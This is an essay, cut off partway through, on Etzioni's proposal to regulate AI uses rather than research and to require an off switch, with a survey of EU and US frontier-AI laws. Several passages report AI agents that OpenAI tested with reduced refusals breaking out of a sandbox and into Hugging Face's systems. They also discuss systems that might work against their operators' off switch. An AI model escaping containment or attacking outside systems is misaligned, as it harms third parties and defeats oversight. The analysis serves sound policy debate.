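# Regulating what AI does rather than AI research, and requiring a human off switch

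## The proposal and where it came from

In September 2017 the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed that governments regulate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do and leave AI research alone. He added that every AI system must have an "impregnable" off switch. Nine years later, lawmakers still disagree about whether to regulate the uses of AI or its development. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reports that members of both parties in the US Congress have introduced bills that would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their products.

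At the time, Etzioni was a professor at the University of Washington and chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up in 2014. He has since left both posts. *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, a page from the university's Allen School, lists him as a former head of AI2 and the founder of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that built detectors for political deepfakes. As head of an AI laboratory, he had an obvious interest in sparing AI research from regulation, though he also asked for rules that would bind anyone who used the results.

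### The op-ed and the article

According to the press list in AI2's *Oren Etzioni*, The New York Times published Etzioni's op-ed, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, on 1 September 2017. The Community Voice, a newspaper in Wichita, Kansas, reprinted it. Etzioni was responding to the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had told the governors of the American states to regulate AI "before it's too late" because it threatened humanity's existence. Etzioni thought Musk was mistaking science fiction for science. He agreed that AI raised real concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy, but he opposed a slowdown because he thought China would then overtake the United States.

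His alternative was two sentences long. He wrote that nobody should turn AI into a weapon and that any AI must have an off switch. Beyond that, he thought governments should regulate the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of driverless cars, rather than try to define or restrain a field he called amorphous.

In the rest of the op-ed, Etzioni tries to improve on the three laws that the writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942. The robots had to avoid harming humans, obey them, and stay intact, in that order of priority. Etzioni found the laws elegant but too vague to apply, because nobody knows how to tell a computer what harm is. His usual example was an assistant program that is told to free up space on a hard disk and deletes years of work its owner never backed up. So he aimed his own rules at the people behind the machine, whose compliance a court can judge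 without a general theory of harm, as when a car runs a red light.

Etzioni's first rule puts an AI system under every law that applies to its human operator, whether the operator is a private person, a company or a government. A trader's software may not manipulate the stock market, for example, and the FBI may not use a bot to entrap people. He wanted the common law amended so that owners could not use "My A.I. did it" as an excuse by claiming that they had failed to understand or foresee what their system would do. The second rule requires an AI system to disclose that it is not human. He pointed to Jill Watson, a bot that students in an online course at Georgia Tech had taken for a human teaching assistant, and to a fake video of Barack Obama that researchers at his own university had just made. Under the third rule, an AI system may not keep or pass on confidential information without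 explicit approval from its source. He had in mind smart speakers, talking dolls and robot vacuum cleaners that map the house. He called the three rules "sound but far from complete".

The following year Etzioni (2018) filled some of the gaps in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, which Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, printed as one side of a debate. He distinguished more sharply than in the op-ed between AI research, which governments should avoid regulating, and applications in fields such as transport, medicine, politics and entertainment, which they should regulate. He now had five guidelines: no weapons, responsibility, disclosure, privacy, and no added bias. Responsibility, disclosure and privacy came from the op-ed's rules. The ban on weapons, an aside in the op-ed, now came first, and the guideline on bias was new. Lending software that finds more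 defaults among one racial group in past records will carry that pattern into decisions about new borrowers, and Etzioni wanted regulators to insist on mathematical methods that keep algorithms from making existing bias worse.

He did not want a new agency for AI because he thought a single regulator "would probably be unworkable". Instead, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Homeland Security could each apply the guidelines in their own fields, much as regulators already deal with exploding air bags and contaminated meat. If no agency covered a harmful application, society would have to spot it early and find an agency to take it on. He admitted that the privacy guideline was a fairly radical departure from American policy and would need new legislation.

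Some items on this list regulate how AI is built rather than its effects. A ban on creating "AI-enabled killing machines" applies to building them, however anyone might later use them. Etzioni also asked that AI be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its decision, and engineers have to settle that during design.

A scholar at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, had already objected to relying on existing agencies. Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had published an essay on regulation in the summer of 2017, and the scholar replied that autumn in *Eyes on AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The scholar agreed with the Etzionis that fear of human extinction did not justify regulating AI development across the board, but argued that somebody still had to monitor scientific discovery and decide which inventions were fit to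 deploy. Existing laws and authorities, in the scholar's view, were "sadly inadequate" for the job. The scholar expected more from industry standards and from safeguards that engineers build in, both backed by enforcement.

### The off switch in Etzioni's statements

The idea of a human off switch is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 BBC talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as one way people might keep thinking machines subservient. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, pointed out in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, so its makers should be sure of the purpose they put into it.

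Etzioni gave the off switch half a sentence in his op-ed. A year earlier, he and his father had called for a different safeguard, as his university's computer science department announced (UW CSE, 2016). They proposed "AI guardians", programs that would oversee other AI programs and hold them to law and ethical norms, as accountants watch over businesses.

Etzioni gave the off switch far more weight when he spoke in public. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology on 4 October 2017, Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, put it ahead of all his other suggestions and called it "a fundamental principle". He offered it to audience members who had raised their hands to say that AI worried them. His example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order while trying to kill him. This is a demanding example, since the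 switch would have to work even while HAL resisted. Etzioni said people need to be able to just turn such a computer off, then went straight on to the difficulty of regulating research. In February 2018 he gave nearly the same speech to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, again listed the off switch first among his principles. Yet none of the five guidelines in the magazine article published later that year mentioned an off switch. Perhaps he thought of it mainly as reassurance for a lay audience and saw less need to offer it to computer scientists, though he never said so.

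At a 2019 policy summit in Seattle, he again called for an off switch, which the local news site GeekWire paraphrased as "a mandatory kill switch on all AI programs". He also recommended that existing agencies regulate particular applications, "using a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". He asked where ordinary software ends and AI begins, and whether Google or Netflix's recommendations would count as AI. He meant this as a reason to regulate applications one at a time, but it is equally a problem for a switch on all AI programs, because somebody has to decide which programs those are.

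In a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, he argued that certain early signs would precede human-level AI, and that once they appeared there would still be "ample time" to design robust off switches. In 2017, he had asked for an "impregnable" off switch on every system from the start. The two positions are partly compatible, since pulling the plug is enough to stop a chess program, while a human-level system may need something better.

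Etzioni's latest statements are in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), a column of 11 October that describes his debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is far more worried about AI than he is. They agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access prevents some of the harm that an off switch would otherwise have to stop. For example, nobody needs to stop a program from emptying a bank account it cannot reach. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame for an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The answer matters a good deal for the off switch, because a system that works against its operators may also work against the switch. It hardly matters for Etzioni's rule on responsibility, under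 which "the AI did it" is no excuse in either case.

Rikki Schlott, who moderated the debate for the New York Post, reports in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that both men wanted AI regulated. But Etzioni told her he was "terrified" of what the democratic process produces when people regulate, out of fear, something they do not understand. In the 2018 magazine article, he had similarly warned against rules that lawmakers throw together in response to a popular outcry, which he blamed on alarmists such as Musk.

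### The technical terms

Etzioni based his 2017 and 2018 speeches on a distinction between intelligence and autonomy. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was intelligent in one narrow way but had almost no autonomy, as it could not even choose to play a different game. A computer virus has no intelligence but does great damage because it copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's permission. Etzioni thought that the danger came from autonomy and that AI had very little of it. He told both audiences that a hundred driverless cars were not going to band together and take over the White House. Developers have since put much of their effort into adding autonomy.

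A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and training is the process that fits the function to data. Etzioni explained training with pictures of cats and dogs. People choose the categories, represent each example as a list of numbers and label it by hand. An algorithm then finds the statistical pattern that connects the numbers to the labels, and the resulting model can label new pictures. Training for the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude starts in a similar way, but the algorithm learns to predict the next fragment of a text. That fragment is already in the text, so nobody has to label billions of examples.

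Training produces a set of weights, the numbers a model uses to compute its outputs. A large model has many billions of them. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs or actions. It can happen on many machines at once, each with its own copy, so halting it on one machine leaves the other copies running.

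A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually define such models by the computing power or money used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a model with open weights.

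An agent is a model joined to a program, called a harness, that lets the model act. The harness passes the model its instructions, stores its memory and carries out steps such as running code. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the harness like the stage and the script. A harness that loses its connection to OpenAI's model can switch to Anthropic's, and after that to a Chinese one. Since a harness may need only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit on several computers, Nguyen thought that shutting down the whole internet was the only guaranteed way to stop an agent. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a harness can't do anything without a model, and the owners of the largest models can refuse it access. It does hold if another provider or a copy of an open-weight model is still available. Michael Vermeer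 of the research organisation RAND told the paper that the off switch for one building or data centre could be as simple as pulling a plug.

Etzioni's proposal makes two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that the law should address AI's effects through use-based rules, which apply to what people use a system for or what it does to people, regardless of the technique. The alternative is development rules, which apply to building, training or testing a model before anyone outside the developer uses it. The second claim is that humans must always be able to stop the system. Someone who wants governments to license the training of frontier models will probably want an off switch too, while a libertarian might accept liability for driverless cars but deny the state any say in how a program shuts down. The claims also differ in timing, because an off switch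 has to be in place before anything goes wrong, while a rule about effects can wait until an effect occurs.

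## Where research ends and use begins

Etzioni's proposal depends on being able to tell AI research from its applications. About seven stages lie between the idea behind a large language model and its effect on somebody's life, and most of the legal disagreement is about the middle stages.

### From idea to effect

Someone publishes research, such as a better way to train a model, and a developer uses it to train one. The developer's staff test the model to find out how useful it is and whether it will do anything dangerous. The developer then uses the unreleased model internally for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. Next, it releases the model to outsiders as a product, through a paid interface or as downloadable weights. Another company may then build the model into its own product, such as a tool that sorts job applications. That product affects people, including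 applicants who don't get an interview.

Developers don't always keep to this order. They test a model while still training it, and they often retrain it after release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), raises the possibility that models will learn continuously once in use. Every conversation with a customer would then also train the model, and no legal line could separate training from use.

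The table shows how far each type of rule reaches.

| Stage | Use-based rules | Development rules | Developer-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | No, though they can cover methods a company keeps secret |
| Training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Only if the test affects outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Yes, if the law covers that use | Only where the work is building or testing models | Yes |
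| Release | Depends on the meaning of "impact" | They end here | Yes |
| Building into a product | Yes | No | Only if the developer builds the product |
| Effect on people | Yes | No | Only for the developer's part in it |

The line between research and use is hardest to draw when a company uses a model internally. A company that trades shares with its own unreleased model is plainly using it, so a ban on market manipulation applies to that company as it does to other traders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but still think use-based rules are a poor way to deal with frontier models, mainly because a model may pick up dangerous tendencies in training that its users can't detect.

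They would rather regulate the company, an approach they call entity-based. In their sample wording, the law applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The law can then cover anything risky the company does. In one of their examples, a developer guards a secret training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Rules about the developer's models or how customers use them would not prevent that. American banks and insurers already work under rules of this type, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

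A spending threshold determines who the law covers, but not how strict it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from publishing some information to constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant, and they don't choose among them. They expect some companies to try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but think courts could handle this because very few firms are at the frontier and the trick would be obvious. They are less confident about small developers. They admit that rules for large companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem.

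### Two readings of "tangible impact"

Etzioni never said when an impact becomes tangible. On one reading, called here the "release reading", the rules apply once a developer releases a system. On another, the "effects reading", they apply as soon as the system affects anyone outside the laboratory, whether or not its developer has released it.

His words support both. The applications he listed in 2018 sound like products that people can buy, but his rule on responsibility has no exception for prototypes. Under that rule, a trader who manipulates the market with an experimental program is still responsible for doing so.

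Most systems reach outsiders only after release, so the two readings usually give the same answer, but each covers some cases that the other misses. If an agent under test gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers, only the effects reading covers it, because nobody has released the agent. Only the release reading covers a model that is on sale but has no customers yet, so a legislator who follows it can demand safety information before the first sale. Under the effects reading, the law would not apply until somebody used the model.

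People can easily slip from the effects reading to the release reading in an argument. Someone might use the effects reading to defend Etzioni, pointing out that his rules would cover a test agent that attacks strangers, and then use the release reading to object that any rule on unreleased models interferes with research.

The effects reading seems closer to what Etzioni wanted, since responsibility was central to his proposal and he gave no reason to excuse a harm because it happened early. But it is awkward for someone who wants governments to leave research alone. A laboratory that is liable for what gets out has to take precautions during training and testing, and a court that asks whether those precautions were reasonable will be judging research practice. Etzioni could fairly reply that a court does this only after something has gone wrong, whereas a licensing agency would judge every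 laboratory in advance. He would still be conceding that research is not entirely off limits.

### Research and release in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates how AI is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring. Two provisions exempt research.

Article 2(6) excludes any system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If a chemistry department builds a model to predict reactions and uses it only for research, the model stays outside the Act even when the chemists run it every day. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model, including a purely commercial one, until it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exemption depends on timing rather than purpose, so a company loses it when it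 launches the product.

Testing in real-world conditions falls outside the Article 2(8) exemption. The Act defines such testing, roughly, as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. So a company that tries its hiring software on real applicants can't claim the exemption by calling the trial research. If the software is high-risk, the company generally needs official approval of its test plan and the consent of the people involved, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

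European law follows something like the effects reading on testing and is closer to the release reading elsewhere. But it also covers a company's own use of a system for its intended purpose, which counts as "putting into service." A bank that builds credit-scoring software for itself therefore has to follow the rules even if it never sells a copy.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own chapter in the Act, and its duties don't depend on any particular use. A provider that places one on the market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open models can skip the documentation and the information for other companies, unless the model is in the Act's top class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute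 for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats this class as similar, though not identical, to what others call frontier models.

The law presumes that a model belongs to the top class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of a top-class model must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

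Most of these duties start when the model reaches the market, but the threshold concerns training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will, which can happen before training has finished. This fits poorly with an exemption for everything before a model reaches the market. It also means that a law mostly about uses covers some of the development of the largest models.

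### California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. California's SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, that the governor had vetoed.

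Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers it during training, long before it has anything to sell. Any frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify or copy, but giving it to outside testers doesn't count.

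Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

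These duties give the state information about development but no say in what the company trains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach". The duties still conflict with Etzioni's proposal if his research exemption is absolute, but they don't restrain research in the way he feared.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Three states have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation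 at the Frontier* by the campaign group ARI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would apply similar duties across the country. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It combines California's 10^26 threshold with spending tiers much like those Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. That spending threshold averages about a third of the annual amount in the Carnegie paper's sample wording. A large developer must publish a framework, pay for an independent audit every year and report regularly on the risks of internal use. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a Commerce Department-licensed verification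 organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The verifiers examine internal use as well as release.

The bill also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is much less demanding than a research licence, since the statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The emergency powers matter more, because the government could use them to stop research temporarily. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

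| Law or bill | Trigger | Stage reached | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Training, internal use, release | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on new models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | From training to release | Publish a risk framework, register, report incidents | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
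| Illinois SB 315 | Developing one of the largest models | Development and release | Transparency and accountability | Enacted in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training above 10^26 operations; tiers at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years, with revenue tests | Training, internal use, release | Framework and yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

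The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its authors no longer agree on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would let states keep their own stricter laws and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. As of 29 November she had released an outline but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again unless this one passes by early January.

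The line between research and use can also determine which government may act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explained that the draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. States would have kept their authority over whatever happens at or after deployment.

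*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named two Californian laws the draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which clearly concerns development. The other, which the draft would block only in part, requires watermarks on AI-generated content. Engineers have to build in the watermark before release, but its purpose is to let people recognise the content afterwards. Etzioni's rule that an AI system must disclose that it isn't human also concerns both development and use.

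Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no finding that models above the 10^26 threshold are especially likely to be dangerous. Lawmakers chose the figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. The threshold also counts only training, so it can miss models that get better answers by computing for longer during inference. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model of this kind released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

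Measuring the computing used to train a model is also difficult. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether to count the repeated work or the computing used to make artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so covering smaller models that turned out to be dangerous would require a new law.

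### Cases near the line

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a computer with internet access and the agent breaks into another company's systems, as agents from OpenAI did in July 2026. This falls under the effects reading but not the release reading. California's rules here are surprisingly weak. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, but under the text in GovBuddy, the loss of control itself is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that merely exposed data would probably go unreported, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that the test wasn't designed to provoke. The FRONTIER Act drops the death or injury condition, so the developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, excludes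 incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In Europe, the developer would probably argue that it had planned a simulated test, which Article 2(8) protects, and that the agent got out by accident. A regulator could answer that other people's computers are real-world conditions. The definition of real-world testing seems to be written for companies that choose to run a trial on the public, so the developer might well win.

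Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next one. No outsider has the model or has felt an effect from it, so the company is unregulated under both readings. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model whose aims differ from its developer's could pass that fault on to the models it helps build, which is a reason to act anyway. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover this case, chiefly by requiring large developers to report on it. The EU AI Act is vaguer. Its preamble exempts providers from the duties on general-purpose models when they use their own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. A company could call its programming internal, but if the next model is its main product, the code for that model seems fairly essential to the product.

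A university that publishes a model's weights alongside a paper is both doing research and releasing a model. Its staff would call this publication, and Etzioni would presumably want the state to keep out. SB 53 treats it as deployment, because anyone can now copy and modify the model, but the law applies only above 10^26 operations, which few universities could pay for. One that could might count as a "large frontier developer", since many big universities take in more than $500 million a year and the law's definitions don't exempt them. To count as one under the FRONTIER Act, it would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so it would probably have to file only the report on the new model and any incident reports. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research.

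In Europe, the university could not easily claim that the model serves only research once anybody can download it for any purpose. It might do better to argue that it never placed the model on the market, because the Act ties market placement to commercial activity. Under use-based rules, the authorities would leave the university alone and pursue whoever misused the model. This fits Etzioni's proposal, but it relies on the authorities finding the culprit, and the university can't take back the weights.

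In the last case, a hospital group retrains a general model on patient records so that it can suggest diagnoses. This retraining is development, but it is also how a customer adapts a product to a use. Etzioni's approach works well for the finished tool. A health regulator can check how often the tool misses a disease without examining the underlying model's training, and his privacy guideline covers the patient records.

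It is harder to say whether the hospital group has become a developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly any hospital would come near that. SB 53 would also exclude the group, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act has no such wording. It counts the original training run towards the total for a retrained model, and it defines a frontier developer as anyone who trained a model of that size. Read literally, the Act could treat a hospital group that spent a few thousand dollars on retraining as a frontier developer, though the sponsors probably didn't intend that. The group would then have to publish a report before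 offering the tool to other hospitals.

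## The argument for regulating uses, premise by premise

Borderline cases like the hospital group's make work for lawyers, but they don't show that use-based rules are the wrong choice. People who favour such rules give six main reasons:

1. Nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it as such.
2. Harm depends on the setting, so the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.
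3. Existing agencies know their own fields.
4. Limits on research forgo benefits and safety knowledge while rivals carry on.
5. Inquiry and computing deserve protection as freedoms.
6. Rules on models entrench the largest firms.

Etzioni relied mainly on the first, third and fourth premises. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng have argued for most of the others. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he started a company. Ng helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera. The fullest academic version of the argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that governments can manage it in similar ways. Each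 premise is a separate reason, so the case can still hold if one or two are wrong.

### Premise 1: nobody can define AI well enough

In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, Etzioni wrote that AI used to mean chess-playing machines but had become part of social media, cars and medical devices, so nobody could say where dumb machines ended and smart ones began. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point in the Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI*, comparing regulating the technology to regulating the wind. He wrote that American governments had regulated railway rates and the safety of railway workers but not the tracks and switches. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because in 1893 Congress required railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers.

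The thresholds in recent laws avoid much of the problem. Those in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are based on arithmetic operations, revenue and spending, so they don't require a theory of intelligence. Lawyers can argue about which operations to count, but OpenAI could hardly claim to be unsure whether it is a large frontier developer. The premise is false if it means that no law can specify which developers it covers.

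Still, a training threshold already misses some capable models, such as o1-mini, and will probably miss more. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building a capable model. A spending test should stay useful longer, because companies at the frontier will probably keep spending heavily, though Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it leaves a gap for small developers. So thresholds solve the problem of definition for rules about a few very large developers, but not for a rule about every AI system, such as Etzioni's off switch.

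Some use-based rules also face the difficulty of deciding what counts as AI. Under Etzioni's disclosure rule, for example, someone has to decide whether an automated phone menu is an AI that must disclose that it isn't human. His rule against biased lending avoids this problem because discrimination by a lender is just as wrong when it's done with a spreadsheet. The first premise therefore supports laws that apply regardless of technique more strongly than laws written specifically for AI applications.

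Defenders of use-based rules also disagree about where technology ends and products begin. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) gives a foundation model, a general model that others build on, as his example of technology that governments should leave alone. He classes a chat website or medical device that uses the model as an application. Earlier that year, he and LeCun had publicly discussed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun argued that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was no longer research but product development. He still wanted rules only for products that reach the public and could endanger it. But if training a frontier model is product development, regulating it doesn't interfere with research in the way he and Etzioni feared.

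### Premise 2: harm depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker may use a model to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details and write each of them a persuasive email. Each task is harmless on its own, and they are connected only in the attacker's own code, so the model can't distinguish a phishing email from an advertisement. A developer who tries to prevent phishing inside the model will either block honest marketers or fail to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For bioweapons, they would control the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment. They conclude that regulators are right to emphasise use over development, with exceptions such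 as transparency requirements.

If the setting matters this much, a use-based law has to describe it in some detail. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label whole fields such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", because a tool that reads scanned forms is much less worrying than one that makes decisions about people. The EU AI Act partly meets this objection by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

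Agents are harder to regulate by use, because they can end up in settings that nobody chose for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no customer had put them to a dangerous use. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was testing the models internally on a hacking benchmark and had reduced their usual refusals for the test.

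LeCun still thinks the setting was to blame. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the setting that caused the harm was OpenAI's own test environment. A government that wanted to prevent a repeat would naturally set standards for test environments, and those would be development rules. LeCun could avoid such rules by relying on liability, which might work as long as a company can afford to pay for the damage.

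Narayanan and Kapoor had expected tests to catch this sort of behaviour. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, so its makers shut it down and redesign it. They argue that no organisation will trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. OpenAI's agents did fail during testing, as they would have expected, but the failure hurt an outsider.

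### Premise 3: existing agencies know their fields

Etzioni's approach suits the hospital group's diagnostic tool because health regulators already know what a bad diagnosis does to a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies with or without AI, and they would like several regulators to compete. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told a US Senate committee that governments should agree on common standards and concentrate on the gaps in existing regulation. He accepted that these might include transparency requirements and standards for adversarial testing, so his position allows some regulation of models themselves.

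Wheeler agrees that governments should regulate effects, but he is less sure that the agencies can do it. He writes that in the industrial era, a government could set up one purpose-built agency to deal with a technology's effects. AI will be used in so many activities that every level of government will have to oversee it, with an agility that public bodies rarely have. Regulators also had more time to respond to earlier technologies, such as the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

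Knowledge of a field is also of limited use when nobody can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and if it did, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some applications of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The comparison with cars offers limited reassurance, because governments and manufacturers have had over a century to work out safety standards, and in the early decades people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's job.

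By 2026 the two were franker about the weakness of American government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that decades of accumulated veto points and excessive procedure have hobbled it. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on auditing, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, where most sides agree. They would rather fix ordinary policymaking than bypass it.

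A single office could watch the few companies that train frontier models, whereas Etzioni's approach depends on dozens of agencies learning enough about AI to apply their own rules to it. A new AI agency might therefore work better, even though it would come from the same Congress. Premise 3 is true of the existing agencies' knowledge of medicine or finance, but it doesn't follow that they have the staff to regulate AI in those fields, or that Congress will give them the powers to do so.

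### Premise 4: limits on research have costs, and rivals will carry on

This premise combines a prediction that rivals won't stop with a judgement that stopping would be wrong even if they did.

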